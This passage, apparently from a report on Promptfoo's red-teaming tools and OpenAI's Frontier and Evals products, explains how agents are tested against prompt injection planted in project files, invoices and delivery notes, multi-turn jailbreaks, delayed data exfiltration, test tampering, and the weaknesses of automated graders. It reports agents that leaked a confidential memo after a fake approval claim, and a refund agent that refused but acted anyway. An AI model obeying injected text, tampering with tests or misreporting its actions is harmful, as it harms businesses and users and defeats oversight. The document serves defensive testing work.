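The last of these doesn't require an attacker, because a developer in a hurry to get the tests passing could prompt it by accident.

Eight more plugins test for narrower risks, such as an agent contacting unapproved servers or writing insecure code while adding an ordinary feature. One checks whether the agent sets up an automated job that sends out data later. A tester who watched only the agent's session would miss the leak, because the job would run after the agent had finished.

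These tests can often use firmer evidence than a grader's opinion. The tester can plant a fake password, called a canary, and search the agent's replies, commands and files for it. The tester can detect tampering with the project's tests by recording a hash of the test files, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes. A separate program can check the work from a place the agent can't reach. If the team has set up such a check and its report is missing, Promptfoo counts the test as failed.

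Promptfoo gives more weight to proof that an agent did something unsafe than to an offer to do it. An agent might offer to attach a password file to a bug report without opening the file, whereas the refund agent politely refused but acted anyway. In both cases, only a record of the agent's actions can show what happened.

Each test should run in a fresh copy of the project. Otherwise a fake password left over from one test could turn up in the next and make the agent appear to have failed twice.

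A genuine failure can have more than one cause. If a coding agent reads a secret, the model made a bad choice, but the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and limits) may also have left the secret within reach. Model makers can use the failure in training. Most other companies can't retrain the model, so they have to remove the secret or restrict the agent's access.

OpenAI has a direct interest in these tests because it makes a coding agent, Codex. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found a vulnerability in Codex that involved malicious instructions in AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to work on a project. Companies can also compare Promptfoo's results with *CodeIPI*, an independent benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute. It gives agents real bug-fixing tasks with instructions hidden in comments, issue descriptions or README files, then scores whether the agent resists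 the attack, detects it and completes the task. The task score prevents an agent that refuses all work from looking perfectly safe.

### Inspecting code and model files

Promptfoo also has two tools that look for weaknesses without attacking a running application.

Code scanning examines proposed changes to an application's code before the team accepts them. According to Promptfoo's *Code Scanning*, AI agents trace how outside text reaches the model, what the model can do and where its output goes. Suppose a developer at the shop proposes a three-line change that lets the refund agent read delivery notes. The scanner can warn that strangers' text now reaches a model that can issue refunds, even though the change looks harmless by itself and the refund tool may be in a different file. On GitHub, Promptfoo posts its findings as comments on the change, with a severity level and a suggested fix.

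Promptfoo engineer Schneider explains in *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* why a team needs both scanning and red teaming. A code scanner can detect code that relies on the model's instructions for access control, the flaw NVISO built into its chatbot. It can't determine whether an attack will succeed after a long conversation, so somebody has to try it.

Schneider tested the scanner on code changes that had introduced publicly known vulnerabilities. It flagged one in Vanna.AI, which ran code written by a model, and one in LangChain.js, which ran database queries written by a model. In a third case, from LlamaIndex, the scanner detected the problem but didn't report it, because many teams rely on the database's own permissions for protection. It reported the problem after Schneider told it not to assume that such protection existed. A scan that reports no problems can therefore depend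 on an assumption about the rest of the system, so teams should tell the scanner which protections they have. Schneider's examples are useful, but they don't show how often the scanner detects vulnerabilities.

ModelAudit checks the files that contain AI models. The shop doesn't need it while it calls models on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because it never downloads a model file. If it ran a model on its own computers instead, it would have to open a file from somebody else. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* points out that the damage then occurs before the application starts, so attacking the finished application would come too late to prevent it.

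The tool inspects a file's structure "without ever loading or executing" the model, according to *ModelAudit*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. It looks for dangerous commands, hidden programs, passwords and network addresses, among other things. It separates definite security concerns from possible problems and from informational findings, according to Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*. Promptfoo released the scanning engine as open source in March 2026, the month of the OpenAI deal, and by then it covered more than 42 file formats.

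After several rounds of corrections, Chhabria reports no false alarms in a final run on 100 models or in later checks of more than 200 others. With about 300 files tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, and the result doesn't measure how many malicious files the tool would miss. Chhabria acknowledges that every scanner of pickle files will have gaps and recommends that teams use safetensors, a format that can't contain executable code, wherever they can.

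## What the test results can and cannot show

A shop might use a scan report on its refund agent as evidence that the agent has a particular weakness, that the new version is better than the old one, or that the agent is safe.

One confirmed example proves a weakness, however odd the message was and however few tests the shop ran. A payment record showing that the agent refunded the 45-day-old shoes would be enough. An attack that works only occasionally counts too. If a message succeeds one time in 20, a customer who sends it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one refund.

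To show that a new version of an agent is safer, a team needs to test both versions with the same attacks and the same grader, and find a difference larger than chance would produce. The usual command, `promptfoo redteam run`, both writes and runs the attacks, according to Promptfoo, so two scans may use different attacks. A team can instead write the attacks once and run them against both versions with `promptfoo redteam eval`. Conversations will still differ because each new message depends on the agent's last reply. Once developers have used a set of attacks to repair the agent, rerunning it shows only whether they fixed those weaknesses. They need new attacks to test whether the agent resists anything else.

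No scan can prove that the agent is safe, even if every test passes and the grader makes no mistakes.

### What 300 clean tests rule out

Suppose the agent passes all 300 tests in a scan. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% but nothing lower. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this limit.) A 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 customer sessions. To lower the limit to 10 failures in 100,000 sessions, the shop would need to run 30,000 tests with no failures.

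This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of scans. The scan in the previous section had 40 original attacks, one rewording of each and one conversation based on each, so its 120 tests came from 40 ideas. If tests based on the same idea always passed or failed together, the shop would in effect have run only 40 tests. A clean result would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%.

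The calculation also assumes a representative sample, which means sessions drawn at random from those the agent will handle. But the scan uses a model to generate attempts to cheat the shop, and most customers are honest, so the agent will probably fail more often in the scan than in daily use. The scan can also make the agent look too safe, because it includes only the tricks that the model generated. Real attackers don't choose their messages at random, either. A customer who finds one that works can reuse it or post it online, and the agent could go from almost no failures to hundreds in a day. The 1% limit therefore applies to more attacks from the same generator and is weak evidence of how often the agent will fail with the shop's customers.

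The choice of tool narrows the sample further. *AI red-teaming design: threat models and tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a tool's design determines which kinds of attacker a team can imitate, and that an unsuitable tool can lead to false conclusions.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests and the agent actually fails 2% of them. The grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the correct responses.

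| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct responses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged responses (27%) are real failures. The grader is right about 95% of the time, but correct responses outnumber failures by so much that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real failures. The report would show a failure rate of 6.7%, over three times the true rate.

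If someone spends an afternoon reading all 67, the shop gets 18 confirmed failures, which is a useful result. The two failures the grader missed remain undetected among the 933 passes.

A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating those rates from a set of responses that people have also labelled. The team subtracts the false alarm rate from the flagged rate, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

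(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the estimated false alarm rate. An estimate of 4% would give a failure rate of 3.1%, while an estimate of 6% would give 0.8%. To know the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, the shop would have to label about 1,800 correct responses by hand, more than the whole scan contains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a grader is weak, because the formula's denominator gets close to zero. For a scan of this size, reading the flagged responses makes more sense than applying the correction.

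Grader errors can also make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the next version of the agent refuses in plainer language, and the grader now wrongly flags 2% of correct responses instead of 5%. The number of flags drops from 67 to about 38, although the agent still fails 20 tests. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of a reply could raise a safety judge's miss rate for harmful replies by as much as 24 percentage points. The shop could cause the same problem by giving the grader new guidance between scans.

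Long conversations produce more false alarms, because the grader checks every reply. With a 5% false alarm rate per reply, an agent that behaves correctly for ten turns has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 40 conversations, that would be 16 false findings. The real number would probably be lower, since a grader that accepts one refusal in a conversation is likely to accept the next. Still, false alarms could account for some of the 70 to 90% increase in successful attacks that Promptfoo estimates for multi-turn strategies.

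The effect occurs in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) studied Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it had the lowest success rate after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

### How accurate are the graders?

The 90% and 5% above are invented figures. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured the real ones for Promptfoo's graders.

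The closest thing to a measurement of the grader's accuracy is NVISO's demonstration, a scan of about 15 tests in which the grader caught one of two successful attacks. Two attacks are too few to show whether it catches nearly all of them or almost none. NVISO also published the grader's reason for failing another reply: the output "claims to have retrieved and shared real content" from a confidential file. An agent that made up the file's contents without opening it could have failed for the same reason.

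Research on other graders shows that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. Three small, older models caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three small models, so better wording might have improved their results.

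*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports that eight graders, given the same 900 replies to jailbreak attempts, counted between 1.0% and 24.8% of them as successful attacks. Small models gave the three lowest figures, and among the other five graders the highest figure was about twice the lowest. On a second set of 900 replies, one small model found no successful attacks but still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were obvious refusals. A grader can therefore be fairly accurate overall and still be useless for finding weaknesses. The reference judge may also have been too lenient. In a sample from the first set, people counted about 27% of replies as successful attacks, while the judge counted 16.5%.

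A company that uses a large commercial model as its grader would probably avoid the worst of these results, but it might not if it switches to a small local model to save money.

Graders that use fixed rules also make mistakes. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested Garak, another open-source scanner, on about 23,000 replies from three models. Garak's standard graders, which mostly look for set phrases and patterns, disagreed with an LLM judge on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Measured against the verdicts of another model, the standard graders were right 72% of the time and the LLM judge 89%. That model matched a human's verdict on 93% of 200 replies, so both figures are approximate. The fixed rules were more accurate than the LLM judge in four categories, and combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy.

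The evidence that a second LLM judge could sort the real failures from the false alarms is poor. Schwinn and colleagues compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies and found them only slightly better than a coin toss. This was a hard test because the sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals, but the shop's 67 flagged responses are the same kind of sample. Agreement between judges wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either, since on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

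An accurate grader doesn't help if its findings don't affect the release decision. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent, which resembles the shop's. Human reviewers found 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic release check failed none of the conversations. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the release check used only crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge also had no category for mistakes with the cart or the order confirmation, and it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". Before relying on a release check, a team could break its agent on purpose and see whether the check blocks the release.

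### Promptfoo compared with other tools

The best independent test of Promptfoo is *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which ran four automated red-teaming tools against ten open-source agent applications, including a bank assistant, an email agent and an online shop. Each of its 46 scenarios had a rule for the tool to break, and every tool ran three times on each scenario. Instead of using graders, the test had a separate program check the application's records to see whether data had leaked or money had moved.

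| Tool | Successful runs (of 138) | Scenarios broken at least once (of 46) | Average time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT | 35 | 15 | 120 seconds |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 15 | 68 seconds |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 14 | 133 seconds |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 12 | 123 seconds |

Promptfoo succeeded in 25.4% of its runs, level with the two best tools, but its successes were slightly less complete. Some scenarios gave partial credit, for example for leaking one of three secrets. Promptfoo earned full credit in 25 of its 35 successful runs, Dreadnode in 27 and PyRIT in 29.

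Nobody knows how many of the 46 scenarios an attacker could break, so the 25.4% doesn't measure the share of all weaknesses that Promptfoo finds. The four tools together broke 18 scenarios. Promptfoo broke 14 of those, so it missed at least four weaknesses that other tools found. Luck may explain much of the difference between the tools, because in four of the 18 scenarios only one run by one tool succeeded.

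In one scenario, an ordinary employee tries to get a confidential takeover memo through the office assistant. Promptfoo failed in all three runs but succeeded in a separate case study, which may have used different settings. There, the assistant refused at first but relented when the attacker claimed that the project lead had given approval on Slack. It then got the memo's contents from another agent and posted them to the group. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so a team that runs one scan and finds nothing has learned very little about that attack.

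The agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small models that are now dated, and newer ones might give different results. In one scenario, which closely resembles the refund agent's situation, the tools planted text in invoices and notes to try to make a merchant's agent issue an unauthorised refund. None of the tools succeeded in 12 runs in total, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the agent is secure.

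Promptfoo has published its own comparisons of AI models and of rival tools. Without independent figures on its graders' accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of a gap between two models is real. The company's comparison with Garak is also partly a sales document. It describes Garak as still focused on single replies and Promptfoo as the better fit for complex applications.

Automated tools may also miss attacks that people would find. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which human testers were much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over a conversation. Tools have since added such attacks, so the gap may be smaller now. Microsoft uses both human testers and automated tools. Its red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that PyRIT, Microsoft's own tool, moved its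 work from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support.

### Attacks that arrive after release

One objection raised on the day OpenAI announced the acquisition was that tests run before release miss attacks that arrive through the outputs of live tools. For example, a stranger can put new instructions for the AI in a delivery note long after the last scan.

Testers can imitate this to some extent, as Promptfoo's plugins for indirect prompt injection do. The GreyZone tools planted instructions in emails, invoices and product reviews. In one scenario, text planted by the four tools made a shopping agent buy something outside its assigned category in all 12 runs. A test before release can therefore show that an agent too readily follows instructions in outside text, but it can't include the text that attackers will write later. The GreyZone tools also had only one attempt per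 run in these scenarios, while a real attacker could keep rewriting the delivery note until it worked.

Repeated testing addresses part of the objection. According to Promptfoo, teams often run a small set of tests on every proposed code change and a full scan every night. This can catch a weakness soon after a developer adds a tool or a supplier updates a model. It helps less against new kinds of attack, because the nightly scan still includes only attacks the generator can produce.

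Narrow permissions, such as a date check in the payment software, can stop attacks that nobody has predicted. Asking a person to approve each payment also helps. In a GreyZone case study, Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice, and the bank assistant chose the attacker as the payee instead of the real supplier. The assistant's instructions required it to ask the customer to confirm before paying, and the run ended at that step, before any money moved. That safeguard works only if the customer reads the payee's name before agreeing. Checks in code can't stop every abuse either, since a customer who invents a fault in shoes bought last week would still pass a date check with a 30-day limit.

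Monitoring the live application covers what the shop's customers and attackers send, which no scan can do. However, successful attacks are rarer in live use than in a scan, so false alarms become a much bigger problem. Suppose attackers succeed in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and the shop uses the grader from the earlier example to check each session once. The grader would raise 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real, and staff would probably soon stop reading them.

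Exact checks are more practical here. The shop can search its payment records for refunds issued without a manager's exception code on orders over 30 days old, and nearly every match will be a real problem. Leaked addresses and false promises don't appear in payment records, so the shop would still need people to read a sample of conversations. It can add any attack they find to the tests for the next release.

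## OpenAI Frontier and the plan to build testing into it

A shop that tests its refund agent with Promptfoo has to describe the agent, connect it to the program and record its tool calls. OpenAI planned to remove much of that work by building the tests into Frontier, where a company's agents would already be running.

OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier on 5 February 2026, about a month before it announced the Promptfoo deal. It argued that models were capable enough for a lot of office work, but that companies were struggling to build and run agents around them. Each agent saw only part of a company's information, it said, so every new one could add complexity instead of helping. Frontier would manage all of a company's agents in one place, including those it had built itself or bought from other suppliers. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*,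 called the launch OpenAI's most aggressive move yet into the corporate world. The agents could operate other companies' software, such as Salesforce and Workday.

### How Frontier works

OpenAI calls the agents "AI coworkers" and compares setting one up to hiring an employee, who has to learn how the business works, get access to its systems and receive feedback.

Frontier gives agents shared context by connecting to a company's databases, customer records, support tickets and internal applications. The shop's refund agent could find an order, the refund policy and the customer's earlier complaints through the same connections as an agent in the accounts department. According to OpenAI, companies can leave their data where it is.

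On Frontier, agents can work with files, run code and use tools on the company's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. They also build up memories of past interactions, which OpenAI expects to improve their performance. These memories complicate testing, because the shop's refund agent could behave differently in June than it did when tested in May, even if nobody has changed its code.

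Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's account, with explicit permissions. The shop could let the refund agent read orders and issue refunds but not change prices. If the platform enforces those limits in software, it provides the kind of check that NVISO's test chatbot lacked. OpenAI's product page for Frontier also lists detailed logs of what agents do. Because each agent has its own identity, a log can show which one issued a refund.

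Frontier also has built-in evaluation, meant to show managers and agents what is working so that the agents improve with feedback. OpenAI's launch announcement didn't explain how the platform scores an agent's work or whether the evaluation includes attacks.

At the launch, OpenAI described a case in which engineers were spending thousands of hours a year finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents took over the work, collecting logs, internal documents and code and then proposing the most likely cause. OpenAI reports that this cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. That much access also makes an agent a good target for an attacker, because a hidden instruction in one log file could reach a system that reads the company's code.

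### Customers, consultants and later products

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. Dozens of others, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had already piloted its approach. Six younger software companies (Abridge, Ambience, Clay, Decagon, Harvey and Sierra) agreed to design products for the platform. OpenAI also sends its own staff, called "forward deployed engineers", to work alongside customers' teams.

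On 23 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms. According to Fortune (2026), Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey mainly help executives decide where and how to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work of connecting agents to a company's data and cloud systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* noted that details about the product itself remained scarce.

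In an April post, *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer described Frontier as the layer that would govern all of a company's agents (Dresser, 2026). The three Frontier customers in the post, Oracle, State Farm and Uber, had all been on the February list.

Both February announcements said that Frontier was available only to a small set of customers and would become more widely available over the next few months. It isn't clear whether that happened. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI was still marketing the platform, but its product page gave no price or way for companies to sign up on their own. The page described customers by industry instead of by name. It also offered help from engineers at The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to bring AI into companies' daily operations.

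By then OpenAI had released several other products for running agents. OpenAI Presence, for customer service and similar work, came out in July. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), published on 10 September, announced a managed service that lets developers run agents on OpenAI's servers. *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September, announced always-on assistants, with specialist versions for organisations. By 2 December, dots were on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A company could therefore use many OpenAI agents without buying Frontier, and tests built only into Frontier might not cover them.

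### The three capabilities OpenAI promised

When OpenAI announced the deal in March, it promised to build three things for companies with agents on Frontier: automated security testing, testing within development work, and records for oversight and compliance. It called the security tests a "native" part of the platform without defining the word.

The security tests would check for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour that breaks company policy. Promptfoo already tested for all of these, and a built-in version could be useful without new kinds of attack. Its main advantage would be access to more information about the agent. Frontier's records of permissions and connected systems would already contain much of what the shop now has to write in the purpose section of its configuration file. Frontier would also have a log of the agent's actions, so a grader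 wouldn't have to rely on the agent's replies.

Tests that take their rules from the platform can miss mistakes in those rules, though. If someone at the shop mistakenly gave the refund agent permission to waive the 30-day limit, such a test would accept every late refund as correct. To catch the mistake, the shop would still have to write a test based on its own written policy.

OpenAI promised to connect Frontier with the tools that teams use to find, investigate and fix risks during development. Promptfoo had already developed this capability the furthest. Its free program can check every proposed code change. Its enterprise version connected to Jenkins, GitLab CI and GitHub Actions, which build and test code automatically, and gave a team one shared store of prompts, model settings and attacks. In an earlier paid version, from 2025, one person could set up a target for the rest of the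 team to scan.

All of that assumes the agent's behaviour changes only when somebody edits code. On Frontier it can also change when an administrator connects a new database, when the agent's memory grows or when OpenAI updates the model. Staff without technical training can also set up agents there, and they may never use the code repository where Promptfoo's checks run. A platform could start a scan after any of these events and hold back an agent that failed. That would probably be the largest of the three improvements over the separate program.

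The promised records would document a company's tests, track changes over time and help it meet rules on governance, risk and compliance. Promptfoo already had some of this. Its scans include checks based on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The enterprise version added a dashboard for tracking repairs. But a separate testing program records only the tests. If a customer of the shop disputes a refund, an auditor might want to know which version of the agent handled the refund, which tests that version had passed, who approved its release and what the agent did with the order. Frontier could keep all of this in one record, whereas the shop would now have to assemble it from several systems.

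OpenAI's promises were for companies "building agents on Frontier", and it didn't say whether the tests would cover agents from other suppliers, which the platform also manages. It also didn't say where the tests would run. Promptfoo's enterprise customers could install the whole product on their own network, so that their prompts and data never left it. A bank that chose Promptfoo for that reason would want the same from Frontier.

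### Why OpenAI wanted the company

OpenAI argued that evaluation, security and compliance become basic requirements once agents do real work. Srinivas Narayanan, its chief technology officer for business applications, emphasised the Promptfoo team's engineering expertise.

That emphasis makes sense, because the open-source licence already allowed OpenAI to build the free program into a product without buying the company. The purchase also gave it the 23 people who understood the code, the paid platform, the servers that generate attacks, and relationships with large companies. Sacra's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo for Agent Security* argues that the deal was more than an "acquihire", a purchase made mainly to hire a team, and points to the company's many developers and enterprise users. OpenAI may have wanted both the team and the user base, but without a published price it is hard to judge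 how much it was paying for each.

The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave a more technical reason. They wrote that they would build their technology into the "model and infrastructure layers", with access to research that an outside company doesn't have. They didn't explain the phrase, but the difference from their previous position is fairly clear. As an independent company, Promptfoo could send messages to a model, read the replies and recommend fixes, but it couldn't change the model. Inside OpenAI, the team could use successful attacks to train the next model to resist them in every application. It could also help design the software around the model, such as the part that checks an agent's permissions before a tool runs.

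OpenAI's three promises cover only some of this. All are Frontier features, and none commits OpenAI to training its models on what Promptfoo finds. If the founders achieve what they want at the model layer, customers who never run a scan may benefit, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much of a model's improvement came from Promptfoo.

Analysts emphasized how the acquisition could help OpenAI's sales. Sacra thinks OpenAI wants to build security into the product so that cautious customers don't have to buy it separately later. The Next Web considered Promptfoo a good fit because Frontier's agents are exposed to the application-level failures that Webster had built the company to address. OpenAI had reason to care about business customers. Dresser said in April that they provided more than 40% of its revenue, and she expected their share to match that of consumers by the end of the year.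 She also reported that companies were tired of separate AI products that don't work together, a complaint that could apply to security tools.

Built-in tests could make agents easier to approve, but the evidence doesn't show that companies will reject agents without them. A large company's security and legal staff usually have to review an agent before its release, and test results already in the platform could shorten the review. State Farm, an insurer, and several other large companies had adopted Frontier before OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, though they may have had their own testing arrangements or given their agents only low-risk work at first. Neither analysis includes figures on how often missing tests delay or stop a purchase, so the size of their effect on purchases is a guess.

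### OpenAI Red Teaming

The first visible new product, OpenAI Red Teaming, appeared within about three months. It is a managed service for testing AI applications and agents. By late June 2026, *Red teaming*, a short guide in OpenAI's developer documentation, offered the service to enterprise customers. For open-source testing, the guide recommended Promptfoo and linked to its code and instructions.

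"Managed" normally means that the supplier installs and runs the software for the customer. The service can support more coordination, review and reporting than a program on one person's machine. OpenAI's description is brief, but the guide warns customers to submit only "code or other assets" that they own or have permission to test. It also forbids them to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. So the service probably inspects source code, as Promptfoo's code scanner does, as well as attacking running applications.

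The guide leaves out most of what a buyer would need to compare the service with Promptfoo. It doesn't list the attacks, give a price or identify who reads the flagged replies. The last omission is important because automated graders are often wrong. OpenAI didn't state that the service uses Promptfoo's technology, although it would be odd if it didn't, three months after the company agreed to buy a red teaming business. The guide doesn't mention whether customers can test agents that run on competitors' models. The description in OpenAI's *Red teaming* was unchanged in late August.

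It is unclear whether the service has replaced Promptfoo's paid product. The guide refers enterprise customers to OpenAI and everyone else to the free program, without mentioning Promptfoo's own enterprise version. In August, Promptfoo described itself as continuing "as an open-source AI security project", which also suggests that its commercial business had moved to OpenAI.

In November, however, the Promptfoo entry on AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, still listed a commercial tier with enterprise features. That listing may be out of date, since the entry also repeated the user figures from March and its latest product news was several versions behind. The founders had promised existing customers continued service and support, which OpenAI could provide under either name. Most likely, OpenAI's sales staff now offer OpenAI Red Teaming to new enterprise customers, while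 older customers keep some form of the Promptfoo product. Neither company has confirmed this in its public descriptions of the two products.

The free program remained available separately from the new service. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* lists a new release on 25 October and reports that the community edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. That is enough for about 20 scans like the one in the refund agent example, which uses up to 480 probes. A shop that ran the full scan every night could need 14,400 probes a month, so testing even a modest agent could exceed the free allowance.

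### Are the tests running inside Frontier?

In March, OpenAI promised to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, but its public descriptions don't show them at work there. In November, more than eight months after the deal, the Frontier product page listed evaluation, permissions, monitoring and logs but didn't mention Promptfoo or red teaming. The guide to OpenAI Red Teaming, a managed testing service, doesn't mention Frontier.

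Frontier may already have built-in tests that OpenAI hasn't described publicly. OpenAI sells Frontier through its sales staff and sets it up with its own engineers, so customers may have instructions, contracts or release notes that describe features missing from a marketing page. Engineers could also be running Promptfoo by hand for Frontier customers, which would give them the test results without the built-in feature. OpenAI set no deadline in March. The lack of a public description is weak evidence that the work is unfinished and no evidence that OpenAI has abandoned it. A customer could check by asking OpenAI to demonstrate that changing an agent's permissions starts a scan and that a failed scan stops the release.

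OpenAI has described something similar in another product, Presence, which it launched on 22 July (OpenAI, 2026). Presence runs voice and chat agents for jobs such as resolving billing problems. Before releasing an agent, a team can run simulated conversations that include unusual and higher-risk cases. Graders then check whether the agent reached the right result, followed company policy, used its tools correctly and passed the conversation to a person when it should have. One of OpenAI's sample screens shows simulation results for a new refund policy, so Presence would suit the shop's agent well.

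Testing continues after release. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviews problem conversations and proposes changes, and the team can compare each change with the live version before approving it. The service also keeps session records and a history of actions, according to OpenAI's help article on Presence, and can return to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble. OpenAI uses Presence for its own English-language phone support and reports that the agent resolves 75% of issues without a person. That figure measures how often the agent finishes the job, so it could be high even if the agent gave refunds it should have refused.

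These features resemble all three of the March promises, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI has kept them. The launch announcement for Presence mentions neither Promptfoo nor the Frontier platform, and OpenAI says the product came out of years of work with customers, so much of it probably predates the deal. Presence can simulate a difficult customer, but OpenAI hasn't described any tests in which a program attacks the agent and keeps changing its approach until something works. OpenAI or a selected partner also has to set up each deployment, so a small shop would most likely still have to install Promptfoo and write the configuration file itself.

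## The closure of OpenAI's hosted Evals product

On 3 June 2026, less than three months after agreeing to buy Promptfoo, OpenAI told developers it would close its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. The closure covers both the Evals dashboard on OpenAI's website and the Evals API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to Evals.

OpenAI was promoting hosted testing only eight months earlier. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), its launch post for a set of agent tools, lists "manual eval pipelines" among the chores developers had faced until then. Developers who move to Promptfoo have to run their own pipelines again.

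OpenAI hasn't explained the decision. Buying Promptfoo gave it an obvious reason not to maintain a second testing product, but it was also closing other hosted tools. On the same day, it announced the end of Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, and of reusable prompts stored on its servers. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about those prompts, one user observed that OpenAI kept retiring its dashboard products and leaving developers to keep everything in their own code. OpenAI has still released some hosted products, such as the Agents API in September.

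### Did Evals close on time?

According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements, existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. This gave developers 150 days to edit their tests and another 30 days of read-only access.

The read-only stage had begun by 18 November, when OpenAI listed Evals as "Read-only". The shutdown is harder to confirm, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it went ahead. OpenAI still described it as scheduled on 24 November, and so did *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) on 1 December, the day after the deadline.

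OpenAI sometimes closes products later than it first announced. It shut down the Assistants API, an older tool for building assistants, on 26 August 2026, the date it had announced a year before. But it removed the test version of its Realtime API, for voice applications, on 12 May 2026 instead of 27 February as first planned. It also postponed the retirement of a small coding model by about four weeks. Six days before Evals was due to close, OpenAI was still giving the original date, so the product most likely closed on time. A developer with an old account could check by sending the API one request.

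The closure doesn't affect openai/evals, an older GitHub repository that has no dashboard. According to an OpenAI tutorial, users copy the code to their own machines and supply a file of test data and a YAML file that defines the eval. The tests still call OpenAI's models, so a test stops working if OpenAI retires the model it uses.

### What users gain and lose

Hosted Evals and Promptfoo both need test data, a prompt, a model and a way to score the replies. They differ mainly in where a team keeps these and who runs the tests.

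| | Hosted Evals | Promptfoo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and grading rules | On OpenAI's servers | In a file, usually beside the application's code |
| Starting a run | From the dashboard or through OpenAI's API | With a command, on a laptop or in the release pipeline |
| Results | In OpenAI's dashboard | On the machine that ran the tests, unless the team shares them |
| Models from other companies | Some without a separate access key, others through a connection the team set up | Any that Promptfoo can call, usually with the team's own key |

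Keeping tests beside the code makes it easier to keep the two consistent. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, a developer can change the agent's instructions and the test for the 45-day-old shoes together, and a colleague can review both. If the test is in a separate dashboard, someone has to remember to update it, or the next run will fail an agent that correctly approves the refund.

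The file is also easier to move to another product. Langfuse, a competitor, publishes instructions for converting a Promptfoo file. The test cases and grading rules have direct equivalents in Langfuse, but it runs tests from code, so the team also has to write a script.

Hosted Evals also supported models from other companies, so switching to Promptfoo adds less choice of models than it might seem. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, developers could test some third-party models without an account with the supplier's API. With Promptfoo, a team comparing models from three companies normally needs three access keys and pays three bills. When OpenAI launched the Evals API, models from other companies had to support OpenAI's message format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*. Promptfoo is more flexible, because it can call a team's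 own code, whatever format that code uses.

The shared dashboard is probably the biggest loss for staff who don't write code. A support manager could open OpenAI's website and read the refund agent's latest results. With Promptfoo, a developer usually has to run the tests and share the results. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the program can save a run as a JSON file for a colleague to import, but that is more work than opening a web page.

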